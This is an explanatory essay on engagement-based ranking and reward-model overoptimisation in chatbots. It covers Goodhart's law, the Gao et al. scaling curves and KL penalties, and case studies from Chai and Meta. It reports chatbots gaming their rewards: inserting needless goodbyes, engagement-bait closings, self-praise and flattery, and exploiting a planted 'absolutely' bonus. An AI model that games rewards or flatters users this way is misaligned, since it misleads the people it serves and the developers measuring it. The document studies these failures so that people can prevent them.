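Companies rank by engagement partly because people use the resulting feeds more. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, gathered evidence from published research, leaked documents and a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. In one study from 2020, switching users to a chronological feed cut their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic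 feed raised engagement but also shifted their political opinions.

A defender of revealed preference can argue that these people know what they want. Twitter let users switch off the algorithm, and no more than 10% did. Users who are bored by a feed meant to be good for them can also leave, as some participants in the toxicity experiment did when they moved to Reddit. A company that gives people what they say they want helps nobody if those people leave for a competitor that doesn't.

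Surveys have their own weaknesses, besides how few people answer them. Because little is at stake, people can describe the person they would like to be, and they may avoid admitting to reactions that don't sound respectable. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often give different answers when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, almost everyone picks 4 or 5. YouTube responded by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding", so that answers would vary more.

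Chronological feeds can also be worse than algorithmic ones. In the 2020 study, they increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal algorithms also contained rules against low-quality content. This weakens both the case for chronological feeds and the evidence for engagement ranking. When a feed that combines predicted clicks with quality rules beats a chronological one, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from predicting clicks.

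Behaviour is therefore worth using. The practical problem is identifying which behaviour reflects something people value, and companies have tried several ways to do this.

### Predicting survey answers

The most direct way to learn what people want is to ask them. A platform can show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" beneath a small random sample of posts. It can then train a model to predict the answers from people's behaviour and the content, and apply that model to every post. Because the platform chooses when to ask, the people who use the like button most don't dominate the data. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items.

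The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model explains about 4% of the variation. It may still be useful for ranking. If the platform picks posts whose predicted scores are one standard deviation (SD) above average, people's actual satisfaction with them should be about 0.2 SD above average, and these small gains may add up over the many posts a user sees each day. Some models also work better for certain topics or groups of users than for others, so a platform might have to collect extra answers about politics even if it has plenty about other topics.

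In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better longer-term user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

A company can also choose a survey question that will give the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly served to justify a decision managers had already made.

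Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check engagement as well as to train models. A platform could ask people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the moreish feed from the table, the user would want five items and consume ten. Zero unwanted time would be a bad target, because a company could achieve it by driving everyone away.

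### Combining actions in one score

Most feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. In a simplified version with two actions, the score is

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply)

Suppose a recipe has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply, while an argument about immigration has a 5% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a reply. If clicks and replies each have a weight of 1, the recipe scores higher, 0.11 to 0.08. If a reply counts ten times as much as a click, the argument scores higher, 0.35 to 0.20. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the difference in what people see comes only from the weights.

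Choosing the weights is difficult. A company that wants users to stay for years would need a long, large experiment for each combination of weights it tries. It could look for patterns in old data instead, but people who write many comments differ from other users in ways the data may not record. Participants at the workshop found that actions requiring effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, usually matter more for keeping users than quick ones.

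Even an action that takes effort can be a poor sign of what people want. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) presents a model in which each click adds 1 to an item's popularity and each like or share adds a further amount, η. In the model, people with extreme views are more likely to like and share items that match their beliefs. Raising η therefore increases engagement but also moves extreme items up the ranking, where more people click on them, and the average accuracy of what people read falls. The model is a simplification, but Facebook has acted on a similar concern. In 2021, it stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts.

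Adding negative signals to the score can help. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it still trained a model to predict dislikes, using signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. When it added these predictions to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

### Using a trusted signal as an anchor

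A platform can avoid setting the weights by hand if it has one signal whose meaning it trusts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this with Twitter notifications, which had a button labelled "See less often". They assumed that users never press the button on notifications they value. They called it an anchor because it fixes the meaning of every other action.

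Suppose, for example, that Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and recipients value half of them. If people press "See less often" on 40, those 40 must all be among the 500 unwanted ones, so people press it on 8% of unwanted notifications. Now suppose that people replied to 100 of the notifications and pressed "See less often" on one of those 100. At a rate of 8%, one press implies about 12.5 unwanted notifications, so the other 87.5 were valuable. A notification that got a reply would then have about an 88% chance of being valuable.

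This calculation assumes that people press the button on the same share of unwanted notifications whatever else they do, which turned out to be wrong. People often open a notification to see what it is before they reject it. Suppose they clicked on 200 notifications and pressed the button on 12 of those. If people press the button on 8% of unwanted notifications, then 150 of the 200 were unwanted, and a click would look like evidence against value. If the true rate among unwanted notifications that people clicked on is 16%, only 75 were unwanted, and the chance that a clicked notification was valuable rises from 25% to 62.5%.

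The same thing happened with the real data, which covered three days and millions of users. Before the researchers allowed for this behaviour, their model estimated that a clicked notification had a 32% chance of being valuable. Afterwards, the estimates were

| Action | Estimated probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the notifications tab | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
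| Watched a video in the tweet | 77% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |

The model also learned from combinations of actions. A long stretch of activity on Twitter was strong evidence that a user valued a notification if the notification had brought her there, but not if she already had the app open. A simple weighted sum of the actions would not capture this difference.

The estimates still depend on guesses. The researchers set the overall share of valuable notifications at one half, and in part of the calculation they assumed that notifications sent at random were never valuable. They wanted to measure something other than engagement, so they judged the method by whether its estimates made sense, for instance whether replies counted for more than clicks. This check can expose a bad model, as it did with the clicks, but it can't show that users would prefer the resulting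 notifications. The researchers suggest comparing the estimates with surveys and watching whether complaints rise once a platform uses the estimates.

The choice of anchor also matters. People used Twitter's favourite button to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation politely, as well as to show approval.

### Whether people come back

In the two-selves model, the deliberate self decides whether to visit a platform, but the impulsive self can prolong the visit. This suggests that platforms should give more weight to retention, meaning whether people return over months or years, than to how long each visit lasts.

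Long tests have sometimes reversed the results of short ones. Companies usually run an experiment for a week or two before launching a change. When Facebook removed several quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising after three months. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 also reduced clicks at first and improved retention later.

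Retention is still a crude measure of what people gain. In the earlier example, making the feed more moreish cut the user's gain from 10 to 5, but she would keep visiting until it reached zero. Her return shows only that the app is better than her alternatives, which may be poor if all her friends use it. Real people also return out of habit.

Measuring well-being directly instead of using these substitutes is difficult, because changes to ranking usually have effects too small to detect. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. In 2018, after Facebook began to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. Such results don't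 rule out an effect of feeds on well-being. A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills up with diet videos. Experiments on individual users also miss changes in what people decide to post.

### Letting users choose

A platform could also let users decide by blocking topics, asking for less of something or picking their own algorithm. The choice of algorithm can matter. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) measured what participants in an experiment wanted, then had personalised algorithms recommend options to them. Participants picked options that were worth more to them when the algorithm served only their interests.

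On most platforms at the workshop, however, only a few per cent of users used any controls beyond following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as placing a control on every post. The few people who use negative controls provide useful information, because their choices match quality ratings and survey answers well. But some Twitter users abused these controls, reporting or dismissing posts to help their own side of an argument, and some platforms now limit how much influence one person's reports can have.

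People may rarely use a control even when they like what it offers. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A company that inferred people's preferences from their settings would reach very different conclusions depending on the default it had chosen.

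## Why optimising a proxy stops helping

Clicks, survey answers and return visits are proxies, and even a good proxy tends to become less reliable once developers train a system to increase it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

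### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can stop helping. One is regressional Goodhart, in which choosing the option with the highest score partly selects for luck. This affects every inexact measure. For example, a company that tries 1,000 wordings of a reply and keeps the one with the most thumbs-ups will tend to pick one that is good but also happened to be shown to users who were more likely to approve. Its approval rate will probably drop when everyone gets it.

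Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. For example, people who stay on a page for three minutes instead of one are probably more interested, but those who stay for three hours have probably forgotten the tab is open.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a "love" reaction. A pleasant chat that has run its course leads to both a goodbye and a "love" reaction, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a chat pleasant. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and 2.8% with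 aggressive training, and the most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals changes their behaviour in response to the measure. According to a popular story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. If a platform promotes posts that attract comments, publishers can add a provocative question to every post. A trained system might also influence the people who rate it.

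### When the error is luck

The simplest case of regressional Goodhart can be worked out exactly. Let an answer's score be M = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an independent error. Both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. The expected true value of an answer with score m is

E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If both variances are 1, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because V and X are interchangeable and each accounts for half of the score on average. If the error variance rises to 4, large errors are more common than large true values, and the expected true value falls to 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

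The table shows what happens when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | Score, error variance 1 | True value | Score, error variance 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The noisier measure produces higher scores but worse answers. The true value still keeps rising with both measures, so this mechanism alone makes optimisation less helpful than expected but not harmful.

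*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for each score. Discounting can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. An answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1, so it should rank above the answer that scored 4 with an error variance of 4.

Some errors in a proxy don't affect how it ranks answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but choosing the highest one still picks the best answer.

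### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors almost never occur when errors are normally distributed. Some other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Errors in viewing time could be heavy-tailed if a few people leave videos playing all night.

For example, suppose the true value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Then one answer in 1,000 has an error above 10. The table compares this error distribution with a normal one of variance 1.

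| Keep only answers scoring above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a stricter threshold eventually makes the selected answers worse. Nearly every answer that scores above 100 does so because of an enormous error, which provides almost no information about its true value.

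Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that as the selection threshold rises, the average true value returns to its level without selection. Their theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, that the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently thinner tail than the error, and that the error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. They also proved that selection can raise the average true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has a thin enough tail.

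Optimising a proxy can fail even without heavy-tailed errors if the error is not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is correct on average for answers of every quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for mediocre answers, those with true values between −1 and 1, have a normally distributed error with variance 4. A very good answer scores 8 only if its true value is 8, which is extremely rare. A mediocre answer can score 8 with an error between 7 and 9, which is far more common, so the highest scores go to mediocre answers.

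Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a Llama chatbot, the larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores on strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the chatbot's average reward by less than 0.03 while making the chatbot very different from the original. The search covered only a tiny share of possible strings, and thin-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are thin-tailed too.

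In this theorem, extreme optimisation is useless but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this the weak form of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the strong form, optimising the measure damages the goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies.

### When the proxy leaves something out

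Optimisation can also do harm without any random error, if the proxy omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, but attention and screen space are limited, so their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

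Suppose the recommender starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the trade is worthwhile because revenue and engagement quality are scarce. But the system keeps taking resources from whatever the proxy omits, because it can still trade any remaining diversity for a little more revenue, so the proxy keeps rising after the total has started to fall.

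In this example, no quantity falls below zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact.) This holds, for example, when each quantity brings diminishing returns and requires at least some minimum amount of resources. The second is that at least one omitted quantity can fall low enough. The result holds for any fixed proxy that increases with the quantities it includes, whatever algorithm the system uses.

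The theorem describes a system that pursues a fixed goal as far as it can, when every gain uses up limited resources. A company that makes one small change and stops may get the early benefit without the later harm. But it has to look at something other than the proxy to know when to stop.

### The measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly the benefit of optimising a proxy runs out. They couldn't afford enough human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

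They measured how far the chatbot had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the trained model's probabilities P with the starting model's probabilities Q:

KL = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

A chatbot that stops giving half of its usual answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL of ln 2, or about 0.69. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found these formulas for the gold score:

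best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

In best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly it disappears. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from about 150 answers raises the gold score by 1, the maximum. Choosing from 22,000 raises it by only 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

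Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual decline in the gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart, because simple random error would never make the score fall. They warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. The experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want, because the gold model's judgements count as the truth.

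*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. The evidence for this exact formula is thin, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root).

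Researchers differ on how general the rise and fall is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a proof that it is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A developer therefore can't assume that optimising a proxy is safe at first, or that it must eventually do harm. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the proxy overrates.

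### Testing the brakes

Most RLHF systems include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the chatbot sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no higher than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

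The penalty can fail completely if the proxy's rewards have heavy tails. In the earlier example, only one answer in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. A policy could behave normally 99.999% of the time and give such answers the rest of the time. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, but its KL would be only about 0.0003 because so few answers change. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy tails, some policy can always get an arbitrarily high average reward this way with an arbitrarily small KL. If true value has a thin tail, the policy's average true value then stays close to the starting model's. The result doesn't require error and true value to be independent. It shows that such policies exist, though training may not find them. Capping the reward rules them out but can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid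 very large losses.

An ensemble combines several reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. A developer can average their scores, use the lowest one, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. If five models have independent errors of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.2, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 3.3 instead of 2. If all five make the same errors, the expected true value stays at 2. Models trained on the same clicks are likely to share many errors, such as mistaking curiosity for approval. Meta combines different kinds of evidence for a similar reason. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, a model trained on curated comparisons provides the main reward, while predictions of user behaviour play a supporting role because live signals remain noisy even after filtering.

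Early stopping is simple if the developer knows where the peak is, but the proxy score keeps rising past it. To find the peak, the developer needs a separate check, such as new human judgements of the latest answers.

New judgements can also be used to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help. If developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the rounds add up to

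k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

The extra gain is β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea in simulations with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original chatbot each round was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

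Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason to keep updating the proxy. In their model, a designer can include only some of what matters in the proxy, but can choose again at regular intervals, each time picking the quantities that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement as long as the chosen quantities matter more than the rest, the system changes things slowly, and it sacrifices omitted quantities only when that raises the proxy's value. But updating the proxy with new data removes only the errors that the people supplying the data can see.

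In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to remove misleading features from the reward model itself. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers. It is trained to keep information that predicts people's choices and discard the rest, an approach known as an information bottleneck. Answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from ordinary ones in this compressed space, so the researchers could penalise outliers or stop training when their share rose.

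GPT-4 compared four chatbots trained with InfoRM against versions trained with a standard reward model plus a KL penalty. Ties make up the rest of each total.

| Chatbot | Helpfulness: InfoRM won / lost | Harmlessness: InfoRM won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64% / 10% | 35% / 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% / 9% | 38% / 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% / 15% | 30% / 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% / 12% | 25% / 27% |

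InfoRM was clearly better than the ordinary penalty on helpfulness but about level with it on harmlessness. Adding the outlier penalty gave InfoRM a lead on harmlessness with Llama 2 (43% to 16%), Mistral (45% to 20%) and Qwen (34% to 27%).

The same experiments suggest that the KL penalty is worth having. On Llama 2, InfoRM beat the standard reward model in harmlessness by 64% to 8% when the standard model had no penalty. Adding the penalty closed most of that gap, though it seemed to make the chatbot slightly less helpful. Ensembles also did better against InfoRM than a single standard model.

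GPT-4 both judged the comparisons and identified the exploitative answers, so any blind spots it has would affect both results. A more basic limit is that the bottleneck discards only information that doesn't predict people's choices, and flattery does predict them if people reward it.

### Engagement bait

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, show how a chatbot can improve overall while picking up bad habits. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning against a public reward model. One version wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the other answered directly. They then compared each version's answers before and after this training:

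| Change after reinforcement learning | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers ending in engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Answers praising themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |

Engagement bait here means a closing line such as an offer to tell the user more about a related topic. Both versions also scored much higher on chat benchmarks after training, so someone looking only at the overall score would have thought the training had succeeded.

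The researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely", to see how quickly the chatbots would exploit a known flaw. After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of answers from the version that reasoned first and 19% from the other. After 100 steps, it appeared in about 95% of answers from both. The listed training settings include only a very weak KL penalty (λ = 0.001), so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would have helped.

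Some users welcome a closing offer, so it is not always bait. But the increase probably came more from what the reward model scored highly than from what users needed, because the chatbot trained on a different reward, earning "love" reactions, asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

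## Products trained on their users' feedback

Chai, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have published accounts of training a product on its users' reactions. Some of their evidence comes from A/B tests on thousands or millions of people. The rest is the companies' own explanations of why a version succeeded or failed, which they usually did not test with an experiment.

### Chai and the length of a conversation

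Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* described how the company derived a reward signal from these conversations without asking anyone to rate them. In one labelling method, Chai marked a message as good if the user kept talking and bad if the conversation ended there. In another, it marked a message as bad if the user asked for a different one. Chai trained small reward models to predict these labels. For each turn, the chatbot then wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

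For 30 days, Chai gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none. The table shows the change for each reward model relative to the group without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

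The reward that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least, so a company that measured only conversation length would have picked the worst of the three for retention. This fits the two-selves model, in which a longer visit is not necessarily a better one. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real, but the difference between the last two could easily be chance.

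Chai also asked users to rate 5% of messages from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars made no clear difference to conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points). One trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%. Chai concluded that avoiding bad messages matters more than finding the best ones. Another possible explanation is that four-star ratings were so common that they carried little information.

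### Training on hearts

Meta tried a rarer signal in its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that the company chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, leaving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. Hearts may not cause this retention, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

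Meta trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. The model predicted hearts well for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, though Meta had not trained any of them to earn hearts. Across those versions, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

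The company then trained three versions of a chatbot and tested them on live users. Training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 for all three versions, but the weight on hearts varied. The last column shows how a separate reward model, trained on annotators' judgements, scored the answers.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score |
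|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | none |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% |

The aggressive version's gain is too large to be chance, but the moderate version's gain is less certain, with Meta's 95% confidence interval running from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. That calculation treats every message as independent, but one user can leave dozens of hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

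The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks but almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model tended to give low scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

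Meta reports visible reward hacking, such as needless goodbyes, only in the aggressive version. But in an example from the paper's appendix comparing the moderate version with the baseline, a greeting is answered with "It was nice chatting with you." The paper suggests counting hearts only for answers that already have a high helpfulness score. When a developer adds up the rewards instead, a large enough chance of a heart can make up for an unhelpful answer.

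### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta was more cautious with the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the underlying model, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

Each round began with conversations from the version in use. Meta removed private and unsafe material and picked a varied sample, with no more than 3% of the conversations coming from any one character. Annotators compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging one. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrote poor answers. Meta trained the main reward model on the annotators' choices. It also trained smaller models to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would send another message within ten minutes.

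Meta generated several answers to each prompt and kept the best one as a training example if its score was high enough. Meta first trained the chatbot to imitate these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning against the reward model based on annotators' choices. It then compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of users in each group.

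Meta used two measures of success:

breadth = days on which users engaged / (number of users × days in the test)

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in a group use the characters during the week and send 10,000 messages. Depth, measured in messages per active user, is 20. If the 100 lightest users, who sent two messages each, stop using them, depth rises to 9,800 / 400 = 24.5, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so we have to read the two measures together.

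Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both measures. The largest gains over the previous version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Total engagement also grew over the period, though Meta says the new models were not the only reason. Some of the gains came from new features. For example, letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%.

The characters also became better at following instructions. The share of answers that violated a character's description fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 was worse at technical tasks than the Llama model it started from. It scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, down from 68.0%, and 66.6% on a set of programming problems, down from 86.0%. This decline may not matter much to someone chatting with a character, but the engagement figures would not show it.

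### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception, raising breadth by only 0.05% and lowering depth by 2.9%. The version before it had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Before release, Meta checks how often its reward model scores the new version's answer higher than the old version's answer to the same prompt. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers.

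Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot into producing responses that the reward model judged unreliably. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation with a gold model. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60%, keeps it below 65%, and treats a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning.

Meta measured the drop in depth and the unusual win rates, but the link between them is its interpretation. Versions 11 and 12 also used far more emojis than earlier ones, which Meta says looked formulaic, and it corrected this in the following versions. Emojis alone probably don't explain the failure, since version 11 had the same problem and did well. Meta changed the annotation guidelines and the training data as well as limiting the win rate, so it is unclear which change led to the recovery. The 65% limit is based largely on one failure, but it is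 still a sensible precaution, because keeping a win rate down does much less harm than releasing a worse chatbot to millions of people.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct training

Meta experimented with five user signals: continuing the conversation, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only the models that predict continuing and thumbs-up. Meta uses their predictions to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, but not as rewards in reinforcement learning, because it found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

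| Bias | What Meta found | What direct training could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users react to the final answer and not to an earlier clarifying question | Long answers to requests the chatbot hasn't understood |
| Ending bias | Users react at the end, among thanks and good wishes | Flattery and farewells |
| Uneven rates | The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Steering the conversation towards uses that get more approval |
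| Confounding context | The models respond to the mood of earlier messages more than to the quality of the last answer | Almost anything, if the user was already happy |

The third column is partly inference, because Meta describes errors in the reward models but did not test how each error alone would affect a chatbot. But the column's first two entries match what Meta saw when it trained its general assistant on heart reactions, as the assistant added extra goodbyes and left out follow-up questions.

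Choosing examples and direct reinforcement learning differ in degree. If a developer picks the best of a few answers, the chosen answer can't be much stranger than the others. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, so a small preference for flattery can keep growing. Training on examples chosen by a biased model also increases flattery, but more slowly.

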